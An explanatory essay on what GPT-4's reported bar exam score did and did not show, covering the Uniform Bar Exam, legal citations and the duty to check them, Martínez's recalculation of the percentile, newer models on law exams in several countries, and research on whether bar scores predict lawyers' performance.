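# What Bar Exam Scores Failed to Predict About Legal AI in Practice

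## The bar exam, legal citation and how language models answer questions

People in the United States take a bar exam, usually in the summer after law school, to qualify for a licence to practise law. Most states use a shared version, the Uniform Bar Exam (UBE). In March 2023 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that its language model GPT-4 had passed a simulated UBE, and many people took the result as a sign that software could now do legal work. Three months later, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm over a brief containing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Courts have since issued more than two thousand decisions on fabricated or false material in filings. Several things lie between a model's exam score and a filed brief: the conclusion people drew from the score, the text the model produces, the research tool built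 around the model, and whether a lawyer checks the brief before signing it.

### The Uniform Bar Exam

The highest court in each of 56 jurisdictions (the states, the District of Columbia and the territories) decides who may practise there. Of these jurisdictions, 54 use exam material from the non-profit National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE, 2026). In 2025, 41 jurisdictions used the Uniform Bar Examination (UBE), and candidates earned 46,885 scores on it (The Bar Examiner, *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)*). The exam takes twelve hours over two days.

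Half of the score comes from the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE), which has 200 multiple-choice questions. According to NCBE's *Preparing for the MBE*, only 175 of them count, 25 from each of seven subjects such as contracts, evidence and torts (civil wrongs like negligence). The other 25 are trial questions that candidates cannot tell apart from the rest. Each question has four options, and the right one usually follows from general legal principles rather than the law of a particular state. Wrong answers lose no marks, so candidates who don't know an answer should guess, and a random guess will be right one time in four on average.

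Six 30-minute essays make up another 30% of the score. Each question describes an invented dispute. Candidates must identify the legal issues, separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones, and write a reasoned analysis, according to The Bar Examiner's *The Multistate Essay Examination (MEE)*. They work from memory. Graders in each jurisdiction mark the essays. In Arizona, they score each one from 0 to 6, according to the University of Arizona's *Preparing for the MEE*.

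The remaining 20% comes from the Multistate Performance Test (MPT), which consists of two 90-minute practical drafting tasks. This part of the exam is the closest to a junior lawyer's daily work. In a memorandum, a fictional supervising attorney asks for a document such as a brief, a client letter or a contract clause. The candidate gets a File, which holds the facts (some irrelevant, some contradictory), and a Library, which holds the statutes and cases. NCBE's *Preparing for the MPT* states that the Library contains enough law to complete the task. Under the standard instructions, the cases may be real, altered or written for the exam, and candidates may omit page references when citing them. Candidates must therefore read the authorities carefully, but they never have to find one or check whether it exists.

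NCBE scales the written marks to the multiple-choice results and adds the two halves into a total out of 400. A strong score on one half can make up for a weak score on the other. For example, 150 on the multiple choice and 120 on the writing gives 270, which passes everywhere that uses the UBE. On NCBE's current list, passing marks run from 260 in states such as Alabama and Minnesota to 270 in Texas and Pennsylvania, with New York at 266. A candidate with 265 passes in Minnesota but fails in New York. A candidate who sat the exam in one state can use the score to apply in another.

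The mix of test takers also varies. In 2025 the average score was 285.5 in July and 260.0 in February, when many candidates are retaking an exam they have failed. Repeaters do much worse than first-timers. NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* shows that 76% of first-timers and 25% of repeaters passed New York's July 2026 exam. Any claim that a score beats some percentage of test takers therefore depends heavily on which group it is compared with.

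### What else a lawyer needs

Becoming a lawyer takes more than passing the exam. According to WTOP's *Law School Applicants and the Bar Exam* (2026), almost every state requires law school first, normally a three-year postgraduate degree. Every jurisdiction also has character and fitness requirements, according to UDC Law's *Getting Started*, and examiners look into matters such as criminal records and academic dishonesty. The American Bar Association justifies this scrutiny by pointing to how much harm a licensed lawyer can do. All but two jurisdictions also require a separate ethics exam, according to Temple Law School's *Admission to Practice Other Requirements* (2024). This two-hour exam has 60 multiple-choice questions on the rules of professional conduct.

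A law licence allows its holder to advise clients, draft contracts and sign court papers in almost any field of law, and most states require no apprenticeship. Much of the oversight comes after licensing. Conduct rules require senior lawyers to supervise junior ones. State courts can reprimand, suspend or disbar lawyers, and clients who lose money through a lawyer's carelessness can sue for malpractice. These controls depend on the lawyer being a person with a record, a livelihood and assets to lose.

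### The replacement exam of 2026

In July 2026, ten jurisdictions, including Maryland, Missouri and Oregon, gave a new bar exam, the NextGen UBE, for the first time. About 2,640 candidates completed it, and another 647 in Washington State could not because of a technical failure at the venue, according to NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026). New York and Texas will keep the old exam until July 2028, under the timetable in NCBE's *NextGen UBE Decisions by Jurisdiction*, and California has not adopted the new one.

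| | Old UBE | NextGen UBE |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 200 questions, 50% | 120 questions, 49% |
| Shorter written work | Six essays, 30% | Six integrated question sets, 21% |
| Practical drafting | Two 90-minute tasks, 20% | Three tasks of about 60 minutes, 30% |
| Length | 12 hours | 9 hours |
| Scale | 0 to 400 | 500 to 750 |
| Passing marks | 260 to 270 | 610 to 620 |

The weights for the new exam come from Above the Law (2025). An integrated question set contains several questions about one scenario, some requiring short written answers.

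The new exam also tests legal research as a separate skill. NCBE's *NextGen UBE Content Scope* (2025) lists tasks such as ranking a set of sources by authority, suggesting search terms for updating them, and judging whether they are sufficient for the assignment. Candidates may also have to answer questions from memory about a lawyer's duties of competence and of candour toward a court. These changes bring the exam a little closer to practice. According to NCBE's *NextGen UBE Performance Tasks*, however, the drafting tasks still come with a File and a Library that contains the law. Candidates may have to describe how to check a case without having a legal database to check it in.

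### What a citation is

Outside the exam hall, lawyers have to find the law themselves and show the court where they found it. They do that with citations, which follow a compact code. Here is a real one:

*United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, 159 F.2d 169, 173 (2d Cir. 1947)

The case name comes first and gives the parties. The number 159 is the volume, and "F.2d" is the second series of the *Federal Reporter*, which prints decisions of the federal appeals courts. (Lawyers call any such series a reporter.) The decision begins on page 169, and the passage the lawyer relies on is on page 173. The brackets hold the court, here the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, and the year of the decision. For a Supreme Court case, lawyers put only the year in brackets because the reporter already identifies the court.

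The case concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was absent. On page 173 Judge Learned Hand set out a formula that law students still learn, under which an owner is negligent for failing to take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm the accident would do.

Courts care about such references because American law relies heavily on precedent, and judges are expected to follow earlier decisions of the courts above them. The bracket at the end matters because it shows which court made the decision and when. A Second Circuit ruling binds federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont on questions of federal law, but it is only persuasive for a federal judge in Texas. The date matters because a later court may have overruled the decision, and careful lawyers check for that before relying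 on it. A judge with hundreds of open cases cannot research every point from scratch. The citation lets the judge and the opposing lawyer go straight to the page and see whether it supports the argument.

### The duty to check

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 makes whoever signs a court paper responsible for checking it. At least one lawyer must sign every written motion or similar paper in a federal civil case, and a litigant without a lawyer must sign personally. By presenting the paper to the court, the signer certifies several things "to the best of the person's knowledge, information, and belief ...". These include that the legal arguments rest on existing law or on a non-frivolous case for changing it, and that the factual claims have, or will probably have, supporting evidence.

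The rule requires a reasonable inquiry, and since an amendment in 1983, honest belief alone has not been enough. A lawyer who sincerely trusted a bad citation can still break the rule by not looking it up, whether a trainee, a colleague or software wrote the draft. A judge who finds a violation may impose a sanction, such as a fine or a reprimand, but no heavier than it takes to deter a repeat, and the lawyer's firm normally shares the responsibility. If the opponent asks for the sanction, the signer first gets 21 days to withdraw the paper. Judges can also act on their own initiative, after ordering the signer to explain. State courts have their own versions of the rule, and the profession's conduct rules separately forbid knowingly false statements of law to a court.

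### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes how likely each possible next token is, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers train the model on an enormous body of writing. The model predicts the next token, and a training procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more likely. Further training, on examples and ratings of good answers, trains the model to answer questions. To write a reply, the model selects a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Current products often generate lengthy working before the answer and can use a search engine along the way, but they still write one token at a time.

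After "*United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, 159 F.2d", a good model will almost certainly continue with the page number, 169, because judges, professors and students have written that citation so many times. For a case that hardly anyone has written about, the model still predicts a number in the right format, without looking it up.

Oranje (2023), the managing director of assessment programmes at NCBE, gave bar examiners a similar account when GPT-4 appeared. He wrote that models infer relationships that their data never showed directly, and that models built on general text also pick up the mistakes of non-experts. But he thought a machine with so much recorded expertise to draw on should do very well on a bar exam, and he was "surprised and disappointed" that GPT-4 had not managed a perfect score. That seems a fair view of the exam, because its questions mostly concern settled general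 principles that textbooks and revision guides often repeat, and prediction from text should work best on such material.

Hallucination is the usual word for false output that a model presents as fact. Some researchers count only invented sources, while others also count real sources that do not support the answer, so a hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

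In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, the system searches for relevant documents before the model writes its answer. It turns the user's question into a query, runs it against a collection of documents and copies the best matches into the model's input. A general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, can do this with web pages. Legal research tools, which legal publishers sell to lawyers, use a database of court decisions and statutes. The model can then copy real citations from the retrieved documents, and the user can click through to the source. But the search may return the wrong case or an overruled one, and the model may describe even the right case incorrectly.

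Lawyers therefore have two different errors to look for. A fabricated citation refers to a decision that does not exist. If a brief attached an invented case name to 159 F.2d 169, a judge who looked it up would find *Carroll Towing* instead. A misrepresented authority is a real case or statute that the brief misquotes, or that does not support the point. A brief could cite *Carroll Towing* correctly but claim it holds that barge owners must pay for accidents however careful they were, which it does not. Anyone with access to a legal database can expose the invented case in a minute or two. Exposing the misuse of a real case requires reading the opinion, and in closer cases competent lawyers will disagree about what a decision stands for.

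### What a test score can forecast

Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts a later outcome that matters. To measure it for the written test for a driving licence, a researcher could record the scores of several thousand learners, count each driver's crashes over the next couple of years, and calculate how closely the scores and crashes are correlated. If the correlation is very weak, an insurer can learn little about a driver's crash risk from the score, even if the questions were fair and demanding.

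The same study is harder to run on a bar exam. People who fail do not get to practise, so their work is missing from the comparison, and good legal work is much harder to count than crashes. Without such a study, people judge the exam by how closely it resembles the job. Eric Martínez (2023) does this in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* and finds the UBE a doubtful proxy for competence in both people and machines. He argues that its content is not the law of any actual jurisdiction and that its tasks, especially the multiple-choice questions, are unlike what lawyers do. The obvious reply to his second point is that the exam includes practical drafting tasks, which were worth a fifth of the marks in the exam GPT-4 took.

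## How GPT-4's bar exam score was produced and re-examined

Four researchers from outside OpenAI ran GPT-4's bar exam with early access to the model. They published the details in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024). Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito were legal academics. Shang Gao and Pablo Arredondo worked for Casetext, a legal software company that had recently launched CoCounsel, an assistant for lawyers. When the results came out, Casetext confirmed that CoCounsel ran on GPT-4, according to LawNext's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023). Half the team worked for a company that stood to gain from a high score. That doesn't make the score wrong, but it matters for the essays because the team marked them itself.

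A few months earlier, in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022), Katz and Bommarito gave the multiple-choice half of the exam to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which got 50.3% right with the best prompt they found. They predicted that a model would pass that half within 18 months, and GPT-4 did so in less than three.

### How the researchers ran the exam

For the multiple-choice half, the team bought a full-length practice exam of official questions from past years. The six essay questions and two drafting tasks came from the July 2022 exam, which state bars publish along with some good answers by real candidates.

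The team gave GPT-4 no worked examples. Their software sent the multiple-choice questions one at a time, with an instruction to answer as if taking the bar exam and to rank the best three options. One version of the prompt also asked for a justification and a legal authority. They tried both versions at three temperatures (a setting that controls how often the model picks a less likely token) and ran each combination three times, for 18 runs in total.

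Averaged over those runs, GPT-4 got 75.7% of the questions right. The version of ChatGPT available at the time got 49.2%, and human candidates average about 68%. GPT-4 did best in contracts, with 88.1% against a human average of 70%, but it scored below the human average in torts (64.9% against 71%) and slightly below it in constitutional law.

The written half needed more preparation. Katz and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 wrote more detailed answers when it received one part of a question at a time, so they split up each essay question and lightly reworded the parts into full sentences. They did the same with the drafting tasks. GPT-4 received the first task, a family law memo, in four pieces, each with the File and the Library of legal materials placed before the request. A human candidate gets the whole assignment at once and must plan a single document in 90 minutes. Splitting the task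 removes some of that planning, though probably not the hardest part.

The researchers had expected GPT-4 to do badly on the drafting tasks, because candidates must ignore real law and work only from the Library. To their surprise, it mostly managed to do so. In the family law memo, GPT-4 got two points right that ChatGPT got wrong. It identified which of two fictional states' laws governed the annulment of a marriage, and it recognised that the court could annul the marriage but had no power over property in the other state.

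Two of the authors, a tenured law professor and a lawyer licensed in several jurisdictions, marked the written answers out of six. They compared them with the published good answers and debated each mark, aiming to be somewhat conservative. Some colleagues also marked samples and gave equal or higher marks. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 on both the essays and the drafting tasks. Its essay marks ranged from 5.0 on evidence to 3.5 on civil procedure, where it wrongly answered a question about whether a federal court could still hear a case after another party had joined. Like many law students, it also had trouble with the rule against perpetuities, which limits how far into the future a gift of property can take effect.

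The total comes from three numbers:

- Multiple choice: 75.7% correct, which converts to 157 points out of 200
- Essays: 4.2/6 × 120 = 84 points
- Drafting tasks: 4.2/6 × 80 = 56 points

GPT-4's total score was 297. Katz and colleagues wrote in their March 2023 draft that the best multiple-choice prompt would raise it to 298 or higher, and OpenAI used 298. Arizona then had the highest passing mark of any state, 273, so GPT-4's score was high enough to pass everywhere.

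The two written figures are simple proportions of the available points. In a real exam, written scores are scaled to multiple-choice results, so the points for an average of 4.2 also depend on how the other candidates in the jurisdiction did. The researchers had no group of candidates to scale against, so the written score is a reasonable guess at what GPT-4 would have received, but it is much less certain than the multiple-choice score.

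Some also worried that GPT-4 had seen the questions in its training data. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) disclosed that the model had seen a minority of the problems in its exam tests. OpenAI said it had rerun each exam without those problems and reported the lower score. *Caveat Lector* (2024) argues that readers should still assume GPT-4 had seen all the past bar questions and their answers, because OpenAI published nothing about how it built the training data. Katz and colleagues addressed this worry in the published version of their paper, reporting that they had worked with OpenAI to check each question and found none in the training data. That is fairly reassuring, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the check.

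### From a footnote to the "top 10%"

GPT-4's score attracted less attention than its percentile. In their March 2023 draft, Katz and colleagues focused on points and passing marks, and mentioned percentiles in a footnote. They wrote that GPT-4's score would be approaching the 90th percentile, based on "a percentile chart from a recent exam administration". They didn't identify the chart, saying only that such charts are generally available online.

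The abstract of OpenAI's technical report gives the same figure, placing GPT-4's result "around the top 10% of test takers". The report repeats the claim in its introduction and results, and its table of exam scores lists "298 / 400 (~90th)". OpenAI explained how it had worked out the percentiles for several other exams in that table, but not for the bar exam. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Eric Martínez checked the references OpenAI gave for its remaining percentiles and found nothing about the Uniform Bar Exam in any of them. The footnote is the closest thing to a published basis for the claim.

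NCBE does not release percentiles for the UBE. Illinois published percentile charts for its own, similar exam until it switched to the UBE in July 2019, and candidates elsewhere used those charts as a rough guide. The footnote used the February 2019 chart, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023).

Reports of the score soon dropped its qualifications. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* kept the word "nearing", but Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) described GPT-4 as "scoring in the 90th percentile". By the end of May, Reuters was reporting that it outperformed nine out of ten human test takers. LLM Stats' *Uniform Bar Exam* leaderboard, where GPT-4 is the only model, lists its score as 0.900. A score of 298 out of 400 would be 0.745, so whoever made the entry seems to have used the percentile as the score.

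### Martínez's recalculation

Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, accepted the 298 for the sake of argument and asked which test-takers GPT-4 had outscored. A score of 300 is at the 90th percentile on the February 2019 chart but only the 70th on the latest available July chart, from 2018. The difference comes from repeat takers, who outnumber first-time takers in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeat takers. The median score was about 264 in February 2019 and about 282 in July.

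The July chart puts GPT-4 at about the 68th percentile. But roughly 23% of July candidates nationally are repeaters too, so Martínez made a separate estimate for first-time takers. He assumed their scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, which is defined by just its mean and standard deviation.

First-time test takers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half, according to NCBE data, and scaling gives the written half roughly the same average, so their mean total score is about 287.6.

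Nobody publishes the standard deviation, so Martínez inferred it from New York, which has the most candidates. If someone knows the passing mark and the share of people who fall below it, the formula is

σ = (x − μ) / z

where x is the passing mark, μ is the mean, and z is the number of standard deviations from the mean that corresponds to the share who failed. Martínez doesn't print his result, but the percentiles in his tables fit a standard deviation of about 35. With New York's passing mark of 266, this corresponds to about 27% of first-timers failing. For 27%, z is about −0.61, and (266 − 287.6) / −0.61 is about 35.

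GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points, or 0.30 standard deviations, above the mean for first-timers. About 62% of a normal distribution lies below that point, so GPT-4 did better than about 62% of first-timers.

The calculation combines a national mean with New York's pass rate, and New York's candidates may not be typical. This hardly affects the result because 298 is close to the mean. A standard deviation of 30 would put that score at the 64th percentile, and one of 40 would put it at the 60th.

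To compare GPT-4 with people who qualify as lawyers, Martínez removed the roughly 31% of first-time takers who scored below 270, the most common passing mark. His abstract and discussion put GPT-4 at the 48th percentile of the remaining group, while his results section and its summary table put it at the 45th. The arithmetic supports the 45th. GPT-4 outscored 62% of all first-timers, and subtracting the 31% who were removed leaves 31%, which is 45% of the remaining 69%. In his conversion table, the 48th percentile corresponds to a score of 300. Both figures place GPT-4 slightly below the middle of the people who passed.

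| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates (Illinois chart) | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates (Illinois chart) | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-timers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last column most undermines the idea that GPT-4 could write like a lawyer. GPT-4's written score of 140 was below the first-timers' average of 143.8 and only five points above 135, which Martínez treated as the passing level for half the exam. The 15th percentile is also the least reliable number in the table. Martínez removed everyone with a written score under 135 as if they had all failed, but some of them passed because of their multiple-choice scores. He admits that this assumption is implausible, though he expects the errors to even out across the two halves of the exam.

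Live Science's article on the correction, *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, wrongly gave the 48th and 15th percentiles as comparisons with first-time candidates. Martínez had calculated them relative to people who passed.

### Checking the score itself

Martínez then reran the multiple-choice half of the exam with two extra temperature settings, repeating each combination of settings five times. GPT-4 averaged 75.6% over 50 runs, closely replicating the original 75.7%.

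He also tested how much the prompt mattered. With only "Please answer the following question", accuracy fell to 70.9%. When he added sample questions with model answers, it rose to 79.5%. These results correspond to scaled scores of about 150 and 164, or the 64th and 87th percentiles of first-timers on the multiple-choice half. If the written score stays at 140, the totals are 290 and 304, roughly the 53rd and 68th percentiles overall. Another equally defensible prompt could therefore have moved GPT-4 several places in any ranking against people. An office user in 2023 would probably have typed something closer to the plain prompt.

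Martínez could not repeat the essay marking in the same way, and he had three complaints about it. The first was that the markers had no rubric. Official graders get guidelines for each question that list the issues a good answer should raise. Katz and colleagues instead compared GPT-4's essays with good answers published by Maryland, whose examiners describe them as neither average nor necessarily perfect. The marks those answers received are not publicly known, so it is hard to say what score an essay compared with them should get.

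His second complaint was that the markers reported no training in bar exam grading, however expert they were in law. The third concerned blinding and calibration. Official graders start by marking 30 practice essays without knowing who wrote them, until they agree on what a 4 or a 5 looks like. The two authors knew they were marking GPT-4. Katz and his co-authors wrote in their draft that the outside colleagues had received "blinded samples", but the published version has "selected samples", a weaker check.

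Martínez also found it suspicious that GPT-4 had improved so much on bar essays but not on other writing exams. On the writing section of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both scored 4 out of 6. This argument seems weaker than the other three, because bar essays earn marks mainly for knowing and applying legal rules, and GPT-4 knew more law than GPT-3.5.

None of this overturns the pass. GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice section, so in a state with a passing mark of 270, it would fail only if its written score dropped from 140 to below 112. The average mark the researchers gave its written answers would have to fall from 4.2 to below about 3.4. Two experienced lawyers who were trying to be strict are unlikely to have overmarked by that much. The percentiles are much more sensitive to marking errors. Martínez calculates that if the markers were too generous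 by only nine points, GPT-4's written work would fall to the 24th percentile of first-time test-takers and below the 5th percentile of people who passed.

When Reuters asked about the criticism in May 2023, Katz and Bommarito stood by the 90th percentile and called it conservative. They said they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and had used results from before the pandemic, which may have set law students back. Neither reason addresses the objection that February candidates are an unusually weak group. The July chart that gives the 68th percentile also dates from before the pandemic. Katz and Bommarito did agree with Martínez that the lack of official score distributions makes any percentile uncertain, and they promised to clear up misunderstandings in the final version.

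In that final version, Katz and colleagues kept the score of 297 and the marks it was based on. They conceded that they could not replicate NCBE's full grading process, and invited readers to judge GPT-4's answers for themselves. When Live Science asked OpenAI for a response, a spokesperson pointed to an appendix of the technical report, where OpenAI had written that collaborators at Casetext and Stanford ran the exam.

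### Newer models and other exams

Legal exams still separate weak models from strong ones, but it is much less clear whether they can rank the strongest models. That depends on the exam's country and how much writing it requires.

American law school exams are the clearest case of models' scores clustering near the top of the scale. Martínez cites a 2023 study in which GPT-4's law school grades ranged from C− to B. In spring 2025, professors at the University of Maryland gave their final exams to o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, and graded it on the same curve as their students. It earned grades from B to A+. A year later they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.5. According to the abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026), GPT-5.5 earned seven grades in the A range, two of them A+, and one B+.

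The professors called this good but "far short of superhuman", and thought GPT-5.5 might have done worse than o3 on some measures. ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* quotes them on an "apparent plateau". The models may have stopped improving at this kind of work, but the exams measure improvement only roughly. A curve has no grade above A+, so it can't show how far a model is ahead of the best student. With only eight grades, a couple of harsh or lenient markers could hide a modest improvement. Most of GPT-5.5's grades were below A+, though, so the exams could still have shown some improvement.

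The multiple-choice bar questions are still used to compare products. In March 2026, the legal AI company Descrybe launched a new system alongside a test comparing it with ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on 200 of these questions. LawNext reported in *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026) that the company checked whether each system had chosen the right option, found the right rule and applied it properly. Descrybe's own product came out ahead. A vendor's test of its own product deserves some suspicion, but checking the reasoning makes sense because a model can pick the right option for a bad reason.

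Scores on multiple-choice exams in India varied more between models, even between those released within a few months of each other. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) compared models with the average marks of the top human scorers on four exams. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top scorers on all four. On the exam for the Delhi judicial service, it averaged 182.5, while GPT-5 Chat matched the top scorers at 162.7. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 150.7, and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 85.9.

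On a written paper in practice and procedure, five graders each marked answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro and by a human, and all five gave the human a higher mark. But the human's marks ranged from 69 to 98, and the human's lead ranged from half a mark to 30 marks. Disagreement on that scale makes Martínez's complaint about calibration look well founded, since Katz and colleagues' marks came from only two people, who decided each mark together.

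In *TW-LegalBench* (2026), five models reached the threshold for Taiwan's bar exam, but none reached it for the harder exam for judges and prosecutors. Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model, scored highest on both, ahead of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, which the researchers partly attributed to training on Chinese text. However, two other language models marked the answers, which makes the five passing results less certain. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), a study of a Polish legal exam, warns against this practice and argues that human examiners are still essential where marks depend on the quality of an argument.

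The results from Japan differ sharply. *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026) reported a pass for a model that checks its own answers. But the Japanese exam has both a multiple-choice test and a written one, on which older models did very badly. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) gave 21 written questions to o3, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Each model answered every question once with no help, once with sample answers in the prompt, and once with the relevant statutes added. Seven members of a Japanese law faculty, one for each subject, marked the 189 answers.

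The average score was 25.6 out of 100. A candidate who scores below 25 in the real exam fails immediately. No answer reached the top category, and only 5% reached the second. Claude 3 Opus scored highest, averaging 37.1 when given both the sample answers and the statutes. GPT-4o stayed below 18 whatever materials it was given. The sample answers fixed some formatting problems, such as answers in bullet points, but graders still complained that the models applied the law to the facts poorly.

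A law graduate also checked every law and precedent that the models mentioned. Choi and colleagues counted a mention as a hallucination if the name or number did not match a real law or precedent, or if a quotation contradicted the original. By that definition, 14.8% of the 2,575 mentions of laws and 66.9% of the 441 mentions of precedents were hallucinations. When the prompt included the statutes, o3's hallucination rate fell from 34.7% to 22.8%, and Claude 3 Opus's fell from 14.6% to 5.1%.

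All three models are old by now, and the graders had no human answers for comparison. But o3 earned grades from B to A+ in Maryland, while the law faculty in Japan put 53 of o3's 63 answers in the lowest category. Some of the gap may come from the settings, since the Maryland professors ran o3 at high effort and the Japanese team left it at medium. More of it probably comes from the language, the stricter marking scale, and the smaller amount of Japanese legal writing in the training data.

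## Whether exam scores carry over from people to models

Susan Case, then NCBE's director of testing, explained in The Bar Examiner in November 2009 that a licensing exam checks whether candidates have enough knowledge and skill when they sit it. NCBE does not present a bar exam score as a forecast of how well someone will practise. Case contrasted licensing exams with the LSAT, the law school entrance test, because schools can compare LSAT scores with first-year grades. There is no comparable measure of how well lawyers practise. Income and awards are easy to count but don't measure service to clients, and ratings depend on who gives them. Some lawyers also know the law well but do bad work because they miss deadlines, abuse alcohol or lie.

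NCBE does assume that exam scores reflect skills beyond those tested. Case wrote that the exam covers only a sample of what new lawyers need, and that examiners infer the scores "would generalize to a broader set of competencies". People who took GPT-4's score as a sign of legal ability made the same inference, so it helps to know how well that inference holds for lawyers.

### Bar scores and ratings of lawyers' work

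The most direct evidence comes from Nevada, where researchers compared the bar scores of 524 recently licensed lawyers with ratings of their work. The researchers, who included David Faigman of the law school UC Law SF, concluded that the exam was not "a robust indicator of what it takes to be a 'good' lawyer" (UC Law SF, 2025).

The team wrote to all 1,414 people who had taken the Nevada exam between 2014 and February 2020 and joined the state's bar. Of these, 37% took part in return for a $10 gift card and some training credits. Each lawyer named two supervisors, two peers and a judge, who rated the lawyer from 1 to 5 on up to 26 skills. Raters saw a description of typical behaviour at each level, so that a 4 would mean roughly the same thing to all of them. The lawyers also rated themselves on five of the skills, including legal analysis and clear writing.

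Lawyers with higher scores got slightly better ratings. After allowing for age, gender, race and time since the exam, a lawyer who scored one standard deviation higher could expect ratings about 4% higher from judges, 2% higher from supervisors and no higher from peers. The table gives the team's upper limit, across all groups of raters, on the share of the variation in ratings that each part of the exam could explain by itself. The correlation is the square root of that share.

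| First-attempt score on | Variation explained, at most | Correlation, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Whole exam | 12% | 0.35 |
| Multiple choice | 10% | 0.32 |
| Practical drafting | 3% | 0.17 |
| Nevada's own essays | 2% | 0.14 |

Surprisingly, scores on the drafting tasks were only weakly related to the ratings, even though these tasks look most like a junior lawyer's work. This may be partly because graders mark only a few drafting tasks, so the score is much noisier than one based on 200 multiple-choice questions. The result is therefore weak evidence against testing people on drafting.

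Nevada Lawyer (2023), the state bar's magazine, called the link between multiple-choice scores and ratings "negligible, although positive". That seems a little harsh. The researchers calculated percentages by dividing the gain in rating points by five, so the judges' 4% is 0.2 of a point. But nearly all the ratings fell between 3 and 5, so 0.2 is a tenth of the range that raters mostly used. The lawyers had also chosen their own raters, and the different groups of raters agreed with one another only modestly. This noise would hide some of the connection between the ratings and any exam.

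### The candidates who never practise

The Nevada figures may also be too low because they leave out candidates who never pass. This omission, called range restriction, lowers the measured correlation even when the exam works as intended.

Suppose eight people take an exam with a passing mark of 270, and all eight are then allowed to practise law so that a researcher can mark their work out of ten.

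| Exam score | 240 | 250 | 260 | 270 | 280 | 290 | 300 | 310 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of work | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 7 |

The correlation between score x and quality y is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. With the scores in tens of points, all eight people give 27 / √(42 × 28), or 0.79. The five who passed give 2 / √(10 × 6.8), or 0.24. A researcher who could study only the licensed lawyers would think the exam nearly useless. Yet everyone who failed it did worse work than everyone who passed.

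The Nevada team reduced this problem by using scores from each lawyer's first attempt, which 84 of the 524 had failed. About half of those 84 received average or better ratings, which is a real point against the exam. Candidates who never passed are still missing, though, and there is a standard correction for that:

corrected r = ru / √[1 + r²(u² − 1)]

Here u is the spread of scores among all candidates divided by the spread among the lawyers in the study. If u were 1.5, to pick a value for illustration, the Nevada maximum of 0.35 would rise to just under 0.5, and the exam would explain about a quarter of the variation in ratings.

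Software does not raise this difficulty. A model that fails the bar exam can still draft a memo, and a researcher can mark it.

### Bar scores and professional discipline

Other researchers have used discipline records, which exist for every licensed lawyer. Anderson and Muller (2019), in *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar*, collected the public records of 240,707 lawyers admitted in California since 1975. They had no access to individual bar scores, so they estimated each lawyer's score from the typical LSAT results at that person's law school. They estimated that a lawyer who scored 1440 out of 2000, California's passing mark at the time, had an 8.8% chance of public discipline over a 35-year career, compared with 3.7% for the average person who passed first time. For a lawyer who scored 1330, the passing mark some law school deans wanted, the estimate was 19%.

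These estimates are weak because they are about law schools, and graduates of less selective schools may more often practise alone or in small firms, where most discipline occurs. But Anderson and Muller also ran a check that didn't use estimated scores. California admits most people who pass the July exam in December and most who pass the February exam in June. The June group, more than half of whom had failed before, had a discipline rate of 9.1% after 35 years, about twice the December group's 4.7%. Anderson and Muller say their measures have modest predictive power and do not claim that low scores cause misconduct.

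*Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (Rozema, 2021) came closer to testing cause and effect. In the 1980s, four states abolished the "diploma privilege", which had let some law graduates practise without taking the exam. Rozema compared lawyers who had passed the exam with lawyers licensed without it. The two groups received public sanctions at similar rates for the first ten years of their careers. Small differences then appeared and grew, but they were still modest after twenty years. The delay is hard to interpret because Anderson and Muller found that hardly any lawyers are disciplined in their first decade.

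Comparisons between states show even less. Public Citizen's *Does the bar exam protect the public or just punish would-be lawyers?* reproduces the abstract of a study covering 2013 to 2018, which found no evidence that states with higher passing marks had less discipline. A modest effect could easily go undetected in such data. Alabama and Iowa publicly disciplined about one lawyer in a hundred in 2019, ten times the rate in Alaska and Rhode Island, and the difference probably has more to do with enforcement than with exams.

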